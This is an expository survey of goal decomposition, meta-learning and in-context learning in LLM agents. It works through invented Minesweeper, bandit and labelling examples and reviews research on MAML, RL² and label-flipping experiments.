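# Goal decomposition and meta-learning in LLM agents: do they learn to learn?

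## How LLM agents work and where their behaviour can change

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text is likely to come next. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop. Software gives the model the state of an environment, such as a code repository, a web shop or a board game, then carries out the action the model writes and returns the result, repeating this until the task ends. Many agents also split a goal into smaller goals, revise their plans when something goes wrong and keep notes on earlier attempts, and some can rewrite their own instructions or code. Researchers often describe these activities as learning, and sometimes as learning to learn. Whether either description fits depends on what changes in the agent and for how long.

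### From a text predictor to an agent

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its output depends on the input and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes the model as a function without memory. After training, any new information has to reach the model through the input. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software pastes the earlier turns into every new input.

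That input is the model's context, and the context window is the most text the model can take in at once. This limit matters in long tasks. The computation that attention requires to relate each token to the others grows with the square of the context's length, so developers cut or shorten old material. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers "compaction", which replaces the contents of the window with a summary as it fills up. Whatever the summary leaves out stops affecting the agent unless it is still stored in a file.

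The scaffold, which some authors call the harness, is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Control logic is ordinary code that determines, for example, when to call the model and how many attempts it gets.

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, write out one turn of the loop. The agent receives an observation *x*, and the scaffold fetches from memory *m* whatever bears on it. The model reasons about both and turns the goal into a plan of one or more actions. One action *u* goes out to a tool or the environment, and a result *o* comes back. Then the memory takes in what has just happened:

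mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = (xₜ, uₜ, oₜ)

In working agents, a single model call often covers the reasoning, the plan and the choice of action. The function ψ is the rule that turns experience into memory, such as "append the result to the log" or "write a paragraph on what went wrong". In these equations, ψ stays fixed while the memory can change at every step.

An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Its record, the sequence of states, actions and scores, is a trajectory.

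### How training changes the weights

In supervised training, a developer supplies pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The model computes its own output for each input, a loss function measures how far that output is from the correct one, and an algorithm works backwards through the network, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many rounds, the developer tests the model on examples that were not in the training data, because a model can do well on its training data by fitting the noise in it. Next-token prediction works the same way but needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the correct answer at every position. If a model is trained this way on much of the internet, its training data very probably includes advice on how to play Minesweeper, which is relevant below.

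Reinforcement learning works with scores where there are no correct answers to copy. In state *s* the agent picks an action *a* according to its policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state and hands back a number, the reward *r*. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

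The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is 10 for a win and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.95, a win on the fifth action gives a return of 10 × 0.95⁴, about 8.1, and a win on the tenth gives about 6.3. Training raises the probability of actions that led to higher returns than expected. This can be hard because the reward may arrive only at the end, which makes it unclear which actions led to it. An agent that always repeats the best action found so far may also never find a better one.

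An LLM agent's policy depends on both the model and the scaffold, and Ren and colleagues write it with both as parameters. The policy can therefore change either because the model's weights change or because the scaffold gives the same model different text.

### Weights, context and stored scaffold

A change to the weights lasts until someone trains the model again, and it can affect every task the model does. Making one is slow and expensive, and a developer nearly always initiates it, even in systems that train on an agent's own experience. In those systems, the agent's episodes supply the data, and a separate optimisation program updates the weights.

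The context changes at every step of an episode, as new observations and reasoning enter it. These changes happen automatically and can alter behaviour drastically, but they are the shortest-lived of all. Ren and colleagues class this working state as ephemeral because the software typically discards or resets it when the task ends.

Stored scaffold lies between the two. It consists of the files that outlive an episode, such as notes, instructions, tools and control code. A change to one of these files lasts until the file is overwritten or deleted, and it is much easier to undo than a change to weights because the old version can be restored. Stored text has no effect until it enters a context. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how this works for skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms.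 At the start, the agent has only each skill's name and a short description in its context. It opens the full instructions if the skill looks relevant, and further files if the instructions point to them. People write most skills, but Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

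A developer may write an agent's file of notes by hand. A fixed script may prompt the model for notes, for example by asking what went wrong after every failed attempt and saving the answer. Or the agent may call a file-writing tool in the middle of a task without being instructed to at that moment. These cases are hard to tell apart from the file alone, but they support different conclusions. If a script is set to save a note after each failure, the existence of the notes is evidence about the person who wrote the script. Only the contents of the notes and the agent's later use of them can be evidence about the agent.

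Designs that keep such changes have multiplied. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, catalogued 108 methods by which programming agents update themselves: two from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, with the third quarter of 2026 still incomplete. They chose the entries by hand, so the counts cannot establish how fast the whole field is growing. Of the 2026 methods, 37 change memory, skills, tools or context, 32 change control code, workflow or the organisation of several agents, and only six change weights. Zhou and colleagues also stress the difference between changing an agent and changing its product, which are easy to confuse in programming because both consist of code. An agent that repairs a faulty program has changed itself only if something from the repair remains and affects later work.

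### An agent plays Minesweeper

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), agents play Minesweeper on a 6×6 grid with three hidden mines. The first click is always safe. An opened cell shows how many of its neighbours, including diagonals, contain mines. If none do, those neighbours open automatically. The agent wins by opening all 33 safe cells, and clicking a mine ends the episode. After a loss, the agent may restart the same board, with the mines in the same places, for up to three attempts in total.

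In this example, an agent with frozen weights plays Minesweeper on an invented board. Frozen weights mean that nobody trains the agent while it plays. It first splits the goal into three steps: open a region to get some numbers, work out which cells must be mines, and open the rest. It then clicks the bottom left corner, which opens 29 cells at once. A dot marks an empty cell, and a question mark marks an unopened one.

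```
        col 1  2  3  4  5  6
row 1       .  .  .  1  ?  ?
row 2       .  .  .  1  2  ?
row 3       .  .  .  .  1  ?
row 4       .  .  .  .  1  ?
row 5       .  .  .  .  1  ?
row 6       .  .  .  .  1  ?
```

The agent's first click was a guess, but from here on it uses the numbers to choose where to click. It has learned in the limited sense that it now has information about the board, but its policy for mapping numbers to clicks is unchanged.

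The agent then opens row 1, column 5, and hits a mine. It could have avoided this mistake, since the 1 in row 1, column 4 touches only one unopened cell, which had to be the mine. The return for the episode is zero. A script then sends the model a second prompt asking it to reflect on the attempt, identify its mistakes and write an improved plan, and pastes the answer into the context of the next attempt. Suppose the answer reads: "There is a mine at row 1, column 5. If a 1 touches only one unopened cell, that cell is a mine."

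It is also too early to call this learning, because the agent has written a text but has not yet acted on it. The text may also be unsound. Jiang and colleagues print a note written by an agent they had trained to use such reflections. In it, the agent recommends opening row 6, column 2 because no opened cell lies next to it, but then writes that the cell borders row 5, column 2, which shows a 2 and is therefore already open. The agent also writes that a mine must be nearby, even though the purpose of the plan is to avoid clicking on mines.

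On its second attempt, the imagined agent makes the same first click, avoids row 1, column 5, opens the four remaining safe cells and wins. With the discount used above, its return rises from 0 to about 8.1. Its behaviour has improved, which most people would call learning, although the first sentence of the note is enough to prevent the fatal click and is useless on any other board.

Luck could also explain a success after a reflection, because a model samples its answers at random and a second try sometimes wins where the first lost. Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small model they had not yet trained on the game, with and without notes written after each failure. Without notes, it won 4.5% of boards on the first attempt and 8.6% within three attempts. With notes, it won 5.5% and 9.8%. The gain from further attempts was 4.1 percentage points without notes and 4.3 with them, so nearly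 all of this model's improvement came from having more tries. A stronger model might make better use of its notes, but the comparison shows why a success after a reflection cannot by itself establish that the reflection helped.

If the agent keeps only the note's second sentence and wins more often across many new boards than it does without that sentence, something has carried over from one task to another. The source of the skill would still be uncertain. The rule about a 1 with a single unopened neighbour is standard advice to beginners, and the model may well have learned it in training. In that case, the note would have helped the model use an ability already in its weights, which is useful but different from acquiring a new one. A developer could also train the model on its winning games, and the improvement would then remain even if every note were deleted.

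The agent's method of learning from failure stays the same throughout these episodes. The script sends the same reflection prompt after the hundredth loss as after the first, and the same frozen model answers it. Suppose instead that over a hundred boards the agent's notes came to hold rules that apply to any board rather than coordinates, and that it therefore needed one failed attempt on a new board where it had once needed two. Its way of improving would then have improved with experience, which is the core of learning to learn, or meta-learning. For any agent that splits goals, revises plans, reflects on failures or rewrites its own code, the question is whether experience has made it better at the task, made it better at learning, or done neither because its abilities came from the script's author or the model's original training.

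## What "learning to learn" means

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defines an algorithm as learning if its performance at a task improves with experience. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a biologist who has measured three insects of a new species and has to predict the length of the next one. The biologist has learned something if the measurements improve the prediction. The definition does not require the biologist to get better at predicting from three measurements, even after repeating the task with many species. Ordinary learning programs don't get better at this either. The computer scientists Vilalta and Drissi point out that such a program always gets the same result when run again on the same data, because it takes no knowledge from one task to another.

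*Learning to Learn* (Thrun and Pratt, 1998) added the condition that a system's performance on each task must improve with the number of tasks it has seen, as well as with experience. Later papers restate this condition in two ways. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) requires performance on a family of tasks to rise with the number of tasks. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) is stricter, requiring the agent to improve faster on each new task, on average, than it did on past ones. An agent that starts each task with a slightly higher score than it had at the start of the previous one, but improves at the same speed, meets only the first requirement. The stricter one is closer to what "learning to learn" ordinarily means, since a higher starting score can come from knowing more rather than from learning better.

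### Three invented agents

Suppose three agents each get four attempts at each of 100 tasks, with these scores in per cent:

| Agent | Task 1, attempts 1 to 4 | Task 100, attempts 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 20, 40, 60, 80 |
| B | 20, 25, 30, 35 | 20, 40, 60, 80 |
| C | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80, 80 |

Agent A learns every task, but it learns the hundredth at the same rate as the first. Agent C scores highest and may be the best one to buy, but it doesn't learn during these tasks. Only agent B clearly shows learning to learn, because its gain per attempt grows from 5 points to 20.

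A and B have identical scores on task 100, so nobody could tell them apart by testing only that task. The evidence is in how their scores change from task to task, and even that can mislead. If the later tasks happened to be easier, an agent whose method never changed could produce B's scores. Giving several copies of the agent the same tasks in different orders would guard against this.

*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports real curves roughly like B's. The researchers trained a neural network on a series of visual tasks in sequence and tracked its accuracy on examples it had not trained on. From the fourth task onwards, accuracy on each new task was higher than on the one before. This could reflect a better start as well as faster gains, so the result more clearly meets the looser condition than the stricter one.

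### The two loops

Researchers who want to produce this effect deliberately usually build two nested loops. The inner loop learns one task. The outer loop runs over many tasks and adjusts how the inner loop learns. With the notation of Hospedales and colleagues slightly simplified, the outer loop has to

minimise over ω the sum Σᵢ F(θᵢ(ω), ω, Vᵢ)

where θᵢ(ω) is the θ that minimises L(θ, ω, Dᵢ)

The second line describes the inner loop. θ (theta) is whatever the learner adjusts while it works on a task, usually the weights of a network. Dᵢ is the training data for task i, and L is the learner's loss on that data. ω (omega) is everything about how to learn that stays fixed during the task, such as the size of each weight update or the starting weights. θᵢ(ω) is therefore the value of θ that the learner reaches on task i with ω fixed.

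In the first line, F is the outer loss, which measures how well the finished learner does on Vᵢ, fresh data from the same task. Σᵢ adds up these losses over all the training tasks, and the outer loop searches for the ω that makes the total smallest. The inner loop depends on ω but cannot change it.

In the Minesweeper example, ω could be the reflection prompt and θᵢ the notes that the model writes about board i. Dᵢ would be the record of the first attempt, and F could be the share of boards lost on the second attempt. An outer loop would try many prompts and keep the one whose notes led to the most wins. The formula fits this case only loosely, because a model that writes a note isn't minimising anything step by step. Hospedales and colleagues likewise consider their own equations strictly accurate for only some methods.

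Researchers test whether the outer loop has worked by running the inner loop on tasks they did not use to choose ω. Hospedales and colleagues warn of "meta-overfitting", in which ω fits the training tasks so closely that it doesn't help with new ones. They say this is relatively common, especially when there are few training tasks.

### MAML: learning where to start

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, in 2017. Its outer loop learns the weights from which training on a new task begins, so ω is itself a full set of weights. One round of training goes as follows:

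1. Draw a few tasks at random.
2. Make a copy of ω for each task and train it briefly on that task's data. With a single step, this gives θᵢ = ω − α∇L(ω, Dᵢ), where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and α is the size of the step.
3. Measure the loss of each trained copy on fresh data from its own task.
4. Discard the copies and move ω a little in the direction that would have made those final losses smaller.

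After many rounds, the model gets the same brief training on a new task, starting from the final ω. This differs from ordinary training because the outer loop evaluates a starting point by the loss *after* a step of learning.

A made-up model with a single weight θ shows how much this can matter. One task has the loss θ², which is smallest at 0. The other has the loss 4(θ − 10)², which is smallest at 10 and is steeper. The step size α is 0.1. Training on both tasks together minimises the sum of the two losses and settles at θ = 8, where the sum is 80. If a separate copy of the model then takes one gradient step on each task, the sum falls to 41.6. MAML settles at θ = 2 instead, where the sum is 260 before the steps but 12.8 after them. A step on the steep task covers 80% of the distance to its minimum, while a step on the shallow task covers only 20%, so the loss after one step is lower when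 the model starts near the shallow task's minimum.

### RL²: learning in memory

With MAML, a model learns a new task through gradient steps, which change its weights. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a network that can learn a new task with its weights frozen, and Wang and colleagues published essentially the same idea in the same month. Both groups used a recurrent neural network, which has a kind of memory called a hidden state, a set of numbers it carries from one step to the next.

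In the version by Duan and colleagues, training consists of a series of trials. In each trial, the network plays a newly drawn task, such as a maze, for several episodes. At every step, the network receives the state of the maze, its own last action, the reward for that action and a flag that shows whether the episode has ended. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same trial and resets when a new trial begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly changes the weights to raise the total reward of a whole trial. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this objective encourages exploration because what the network discovers early on can raise its rewards in later episodes. In terms of the two loops, ω is the weights and θ is the hidden state.

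The simplest tests were bandit problems, in which a player chooses among slot-machine levers that each pay out with a fixed, unknown probability. The player has to balance trying new levers against pulling the best one so far. With ten levers and 100 pulls, the trained network of Duan and colleagues collected 83.5 rewards on average, while random pulling collected 49.9. The Gittins index, a hand-designed method that is in theory optimal for endless play with discounted rewards, collected 82.8. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network collected only 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, and it matched the index's performance. This suggests that the network could represent a better strategy, but the outer loop's training algorithm had failed to find it.

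Wang and colleagues tested more directly what the network was using. They trained it on 20,000 games with two levers, set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new games. It beat two standard methods, but not the Gittins index. When they removed only the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance. A network that had memorised a good sequence of pulls would not have needed the reward, so this is strong evidence that it was learning from its own results within each game.

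In the mazes of Duan and colleagues, the network took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, counting only successful episodes. During training, it always had two episodes per maze. When the researchers gave it five, the last three took 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps, so it did not improve beyond the number of episodes it had trained on. There was less left to discover by then, since the target does not move, but the network still had room to improve because it sometimes forgot where the target was and explored again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, which differed greatly.

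### Transfer, joint training, practice and metacognition

Transfer learning means using what a model learned on one task to do better on another. Agent C's 80% could come from transfer of something it learned before task 1. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish transfer, where the useful knowledge is a by-product of ordinary training on the earlier task, from meta-learning, where an outer loop selects that knowledge because it helps with learning new tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues instead describe transfer as meta-learning with one base task. That seems too broad, since a procedure trained on one task cannot compare how well different starting points serve later learning.

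Multi-task training fits one model to several tasks at once, with the aim of doing well on those same tasks. The survey *Meta-Learning* (2018) excludes it because no task draws on earlier experience with another. A result in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) makes this boundary less clear. Suppose n tasks share a layer of features with W weights, and each task has k further weights of its own. The upper bound on the number of examples required per task then grows in proportion to k + W/n. If W = 1,000 and k = 10, the bound, ignoring constants, is 1,010 examples for a single task but only 20 per task for a hundred tasks. Once the shared features exist, a new task has only its own ten weights to learn. The bound per task falls as the number of tasks grows, much as Thrun and Pratt's condition requires, although the method for fitting the weights has not changed. The chapter notes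 that this is an upper bound, and that proving a real advantage would take a matching lower bound.

Because of cases like this, Hospedales and colleagues call the 1998 definition too wide and reserve the term for systems with an explicit outer objective. Their definition is convenient for classifying algorithms but awkward for judging agents, because someone testing a commercial agent can measure the effect on later tasks but usually cannot see what the developer optimised.

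Practice on a single task is ordinary learning, however long it goes on. Hospedales and colleagues allow for a borderline case in which a researcher trains on the same dataset repeatedly and uses each run to improve the training procedure. This improves how learning happens, even though there is only one task. If an agent repeatedly attempted one Minesweeper board, rising scores alone would not be enough to show that it had improved how it learns, because knowledge of that board would also raise them.

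Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as judging how certain an answer is or looking for the flaw in a plan. This kind of reflection may help an agent learn to learn, but it doesn't show that the agent has done so, because an agent can reflect after every failure and still learn its hundredth task no faster than its first. Reflection also isn't required, since a MAML network can learn a new task in a few steps without anything that resembles it.

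### Schmidhuber's self-referential version

In both MAML and RL², people design the outer loop, and it stops when training ends. Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), was more ambitious. It argued that a system that can learn to learn should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. Since those improvements also follow some strategy, there is no obvious level at which to stop. Schmidhuber proposed applying the strategies to themselves. To do this, the system needs a representation of its own parts that it can inspect and change, and some selection pressure that favours useful changes. One of the designs used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by varying them and keeping the best, to breed better methods of genetic programming.

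Schmidhuber reported that the experiments in the thesis showed no concrete case of self-reference, and he considered the computers of the time clearly too weak to make one likely.

Schmidhuber (2020) still holds to the ambition in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*. He says "true metalearning" requires a learning algorithm written as code that can modify itself in any computable way, inside a framework that keeps only useful modifications. Transfer and the tuning of a few settings do not qualify. MAML would not qualify either, because its outer loop can change only the starting weights. Yet Schmidhuber also uses the term more broadly than this definition allows, listing as metalearning the networks that Sepp Hochreiter trained in 2001 to learn new mathematical functions quickly. Those networks were direct forerunners of RL², and Wang and colleagues note that they too could keep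 learning new tasks with their weights held constant.

### Four claims about an agent

Much of the disagreement goes away once the claims are separate. An adaptation rule is the procedure that turns past experience into changed behaviour, such as a gradient step or a reflection prompt. Somebody who describes an agent as learning to learn may mean any of the following:

1. *The agent adapts.* Its behaviour changes in response to what happens, as when it uses the numbers on a Minesweeper board to choose the next click.
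2. *The agent learns from experience.* It does better at a task because of what happened earlier, and would have done worse without it.
3. *The agent carries a learned adaptation rule.* Training on many tasks produced its way of learning, which is now fixed.
4. *The agent improves its own adaptation rule while in use.* The tasks it works on make it a better learner of the tasks that follow.

These claims need different evidence. A single episode can show that an agent adapts. To show that it learns, a researcher must compare it with a copy that had the same number of attempts but no access to the earlier experience. Showing that the rule was learned requires evidence of where it came from, for example that the agent could not learn new tasks this quickly before its training. If the rule is improving, the agent should show agent B's pattern in normal use, without a developer retraining it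 between tasks.

During training, an RL² network behaves like agent B. Afterwards it behaves like agent A, because it learns each new maze but learns the hundredth no faster than the first. The same would be true of a hand-written learning program, so you can't tell from A's scores whether its learning rule came from training or from a programmer. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a design meant to improve the learning rule while the agent is in use. The code that rewrites the agent is itself editable, so the agent can rewrite that too, although being able to do so isn't evidence that the changes improve the rule.

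Van Duijn and colleagues divide metalearning differently, into static and dynamic kinds. In static metalearning, weights in the inner loops are not affected by what happens in other loops. Their examples include in-context learning, where the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model's weights stay fixed. In dynamic metalearning, the loops affect each other, as when a model is trained on its own successful reasoning. They also count self-reflection as dynamic, even though the weights stay fixed, because the model's answers shape its later prompts, which shape its later answers. In dynamic metalearning, errors can build up, and results can vary widely with the random seed or the wording of a prompt. As remedies, they suggest slowing down one of the loops or using different models for different roles.

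This advice about stability is useful, but it does not settle whether an agent is getting better at learning. The reflection script in the Minesweeper example counts as dynamic, though its adaptation rule never changes, and a trained RL² network counts as static, though it learned its rule from many tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues also call the pretrained model the inner loop and the examples in the prompt a guide to the outer loop. These labels are reversed in RL², where the outer loop is the long training run over many tasks and the inner loop is what the network does with its recent input.

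### Does a fixed rule count?

Whether a learned but fixed rule counts as learning to learn depends partly on what the term covers. An RL² training run as a whole meets Thrun and Pratt's condition, since the network gets better at learning as it sees more tasks. Hospedales and colleagues note that animals' learning strategies improve both within a lifetime and over evolution, and a rule that an animal is born with is still a way of learning. Binz and colleagues similarly distinguish two uses of meta-learning in research, as a theory of how people improve their learning over time and as a tool for constructing a learning algorithm. A finished RL² network is an algorithm constructed with that tool.

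One objection, which is partly right, is that such a network merely works out which of many familiar tasks it is facing. Binz and colleagues show that the training pushes a network towards Bayesian inference, which combines prior assumptions with new data optimally if the assumptions are correct. In their insect example, species average 10 cm in length with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. For measurements of 16, 12 and 15 cm, the best prediction for the next insect is about 13.8 cm, which is below the average of the three measurements because the assumptions pull it towards 10. After training on many simulated species, a recurrent network gives nearly the same predictions without any change to its weights. This is still learning in Mitchell's sense, because the measurements improve the prediction.

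The fixed rule predicts poorly when its assumptions are wrong. Suppose the biologist moves to an island where every species averages 20 cm. After three measurements of 20 cm, the rule predicts about 18.7 cm. If the network's memory resets with each species, as it does between trials in RL², it will make the same mistake on the hundredth species as on the first. A learner that was improving its own rule would adjust to the larger insects after a few species and stop pulling its predictions so far down. So we can say that the fixed network has learned to learn within the family of tasks it trained on, but not that it is still learning to learn. This matters for language models because some researchers regard in-context learning as a learned rule of this kind.

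## In-context learning and pattern matching

A language model can often do a task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described this ability, called in-context learning, in the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. *Nested Learning* (2025) restates their definition, in which the model uses knowledge from pretraining to infer and perform a new task from its context alone. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

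Brown and colleagues also presented in-context learning as meta-learning, with pretraining as the outer loop and the model's use of the examples in its prompt as the inner loop (summarised in *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026). On this view, GPT-3 resembles a trained RL² network, which also learns with its weights frozen. But the designers of RL² chose an objective that rewards fast learning, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text. Hospedales and colleagues, who require an explicit outer objective, would not call GPT-3's training meta-learning, even if the finished model learned just as well.

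Sceptics reply that such a model only matches patterns. Whether that is an objection depends on what they mean by it.

### Three meanings of "pattern matching"

The phrase can refer to three different activities. In copying, the model continues a regularity on the surface of the text, such as a repeated answer. In task recognition, it uses the examples to pick out a task it could already do after pretraining. In task learning, it acquires from the examples a mapping that pretraining did not supply. In the following invented prompt, each activity leads to a different answer for the last word:

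```
lemon     → red
tomato    → green
lettuce   → yellow
banana    → red
cherry    → green
cucumber  → yellow
spinach   →
```

The labels repeat in the order red, green, yellow, so a model that copies will answer "red". A model that relies on recognition will see foods paired with colour words, treat the task as naming each food's colour, and answer "green", even though that rule fits none of the six examples. The rule that does fit labels yellow foods "red", red foods "green" and green foods "yellow", so a model that has learned it will answer "yellow".

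One answer is weak evidence, because a model that guesses among three labels will be right a third of the time. A proper test would use many foods and vary the rule. If the examples labeled green foods "red", a model that learns from them should switch to "red", while one that relies on recognition should keep answering "green".

A model that reliably answers "yellow" may have worked out the shift, or it may have reused the label of lettuce and cucumber because spinach is similar to them. A tester could find out which by removing lettuce and cucumber from the prompt. No remaining example would have the label "yellow", so a model would be unlikely to give that answer without working out the shift or something equivalent.

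### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

The early experiments used much the same method, changing the labels in the examples and measuring the effect on the answers. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, prompting each in two ways. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions, and each prompt contained 16 solved examples by default. When the correct labels were replaced with labels drawn at random from the same set, nearly all the models lost between 0 and 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still generally did better than with no examples.

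Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. So the examples helped mainly by showing the models the kind of text and the possible labels, as task recognition predicts.

This result shows only that models did not need correct labels for tasks they already knew. It does not show that they cannot learn a new rule, because a familiar task does not require one and random labels contain no consistent rule to learn. Wrong labels also sometimes hurt performance more than the averages suggest. The model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

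Flipped labels are a better test because they follow a rule that contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in two-label tasks, for example marking positive reviews as negative and vice versa, and scored the answers against the original labels. With every example flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the new rule about 77.5% of the time. Smaller models changed their answers little, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

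Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar". On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM model scored near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but well above chance with 540 billion. A model cannot rely on the meaning of the labels here, but it still needs the concept of one sentence following from another. It very probably has that concept from pretraining, so what it learns from the prompt is how to connect the concept to new labels.

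Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions, raised the smallest PaLM model's score by 9.6 points with meaningless labels but made the models worse at following flipped ones. When every label is flipped, a model that follows the flipped labels scores below chance against the original ones. Ordinary PaLM models scored as low as 31% on this test, while the tuned versions did not fall below chance. A model that is good at learning new conventions can therefore still fail to follow one that conflicts with its training.

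That resistance appears in other models too. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. A learner with no prior preference would do equally well with both. Text-davinci-002 also falls short of that standard, scoring 77.5% on the flipped rule and 90.3% on the familiar one.

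Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named task recognition and task learning and measured them separately. They measured recognition with random labels, which contain no usable mapping, and learning with arbitrary symbols that had a consistent mapping. Across the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, recognition alone gave respectable scores but did not improve with larger models or more examples. Learning appeared as models grew and improved steadily with more examples. This explains much of the earlier disagreement, because an experiment with small models and familiar tasks will mostly find recognition. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* reports that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

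### When a model memorises tasks and when it learns new ones

Nobody has a full list of the tasks in a large model's training text, so it is hard to prove that a task is new to it. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks they generated themselves. In 2022, Louis Kirsch and colleagues made image-classification tasks by randomly scrambling the inputs and reassigning the labels. Their transformers memorised the tasks when there were few of them, but after training on many, they could learn an unseen task from the examples in their context. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues found a similar threshold in the number of training tasks for regression, where the network has to infer a hidden set of coefficients from pairs of inputs and outputs. Below the threshold, the network behaved as if the coefficients had to be one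 of the sets it had trained on, while above it the predictions came close to those of ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for any coefficients.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced this shift in three settings and described both kinds of behaviour exactly. In their simplest setting, each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls. The network sees balls drawn one at a time, each put back afterwards, and predicts the next colour. A *memorising predictor* considers only the urns from training:

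M(next ball) = Σ p(urn | balls so far) × p(next ball | urn)

Σ adds up the terms for all those urns. A *generalising predictor* does the same calculation over every possible mixture.

Suppose training included only two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 80%, and a new urn produces ten red balls in a row. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 80% urn, so it gives red a probability of 80% on the next draw. That figure will still be 80% after a thousand red balls. A generalising predictor that starts with equal probability on every mixture gives red a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, after the first ten, and moves closer to 100% with each further red ball. The two predictors use the same rule of inference and differ only in which urns they allow for. The memorising predictor is a mathematical version of task recognition, and the generalising one is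 a mathematical version of task learning.

As Wurgaft and colleagues increased the number of training tasks, the transformers moved from memorising to generalising. With a moderate number of tasks, longer training returned them to memorising, so a network that could at first handle new tasks later lost much of that ability. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The generalising solution is simpler, so the network learns it early, but memorising predicts the training tasks better and replaces it if training lasts long enough.

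*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the error of a simplified transformer and shows that greater task diversity can help or harm, depending on how closely the training tasks match the test tasks. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with GPT-2 in which transformers may struggle with mathematical functions unlike those in training and tend to select a function they already know. All these results come from small networks trained on artificial data. They show that the same architecture can end up either recognising familiar tasks or learning new ones, but they don't establish where the threshold lies for a commercial model.

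### Why next-token training leads to adaptation

In-context learning looks like a surprising by-product of predicting text. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that it follows directly from the training objective. The total loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses at each position:

loss = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_L

where c₅, for example, is the average error in predicting the fifth token from the first four. If training succeeds completely, the model's probabilities match those of the data. Each term then falls to the uncertainty that remains about that token once the earlier ones are known. In data with the same statistics at every position, extra context cannot raise this uncertainty on average, and it usually lowers it. A well-trained model must therefore predict better as it sees more context.

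A made-up pair of coins illustrates this. Half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. Before the first toss, a perfect model gives heads a probability of 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the first toss is heads, the sequence is 90% likely to come from the first coin, and the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The uncertainty drops to about 0.68 bits, and over many tosses it approaches 0.47 bits, the randomness of the coin itself. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on several artificial sources of this kind, and the loss at each position converged to the curve they had calculated.

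They also show that a model's performance on one task depends on all the other tasks in its training. With a hundred coins of different biases, the model would have had more possibilities to rule out and would usually have needed more tosses to identify the right one.

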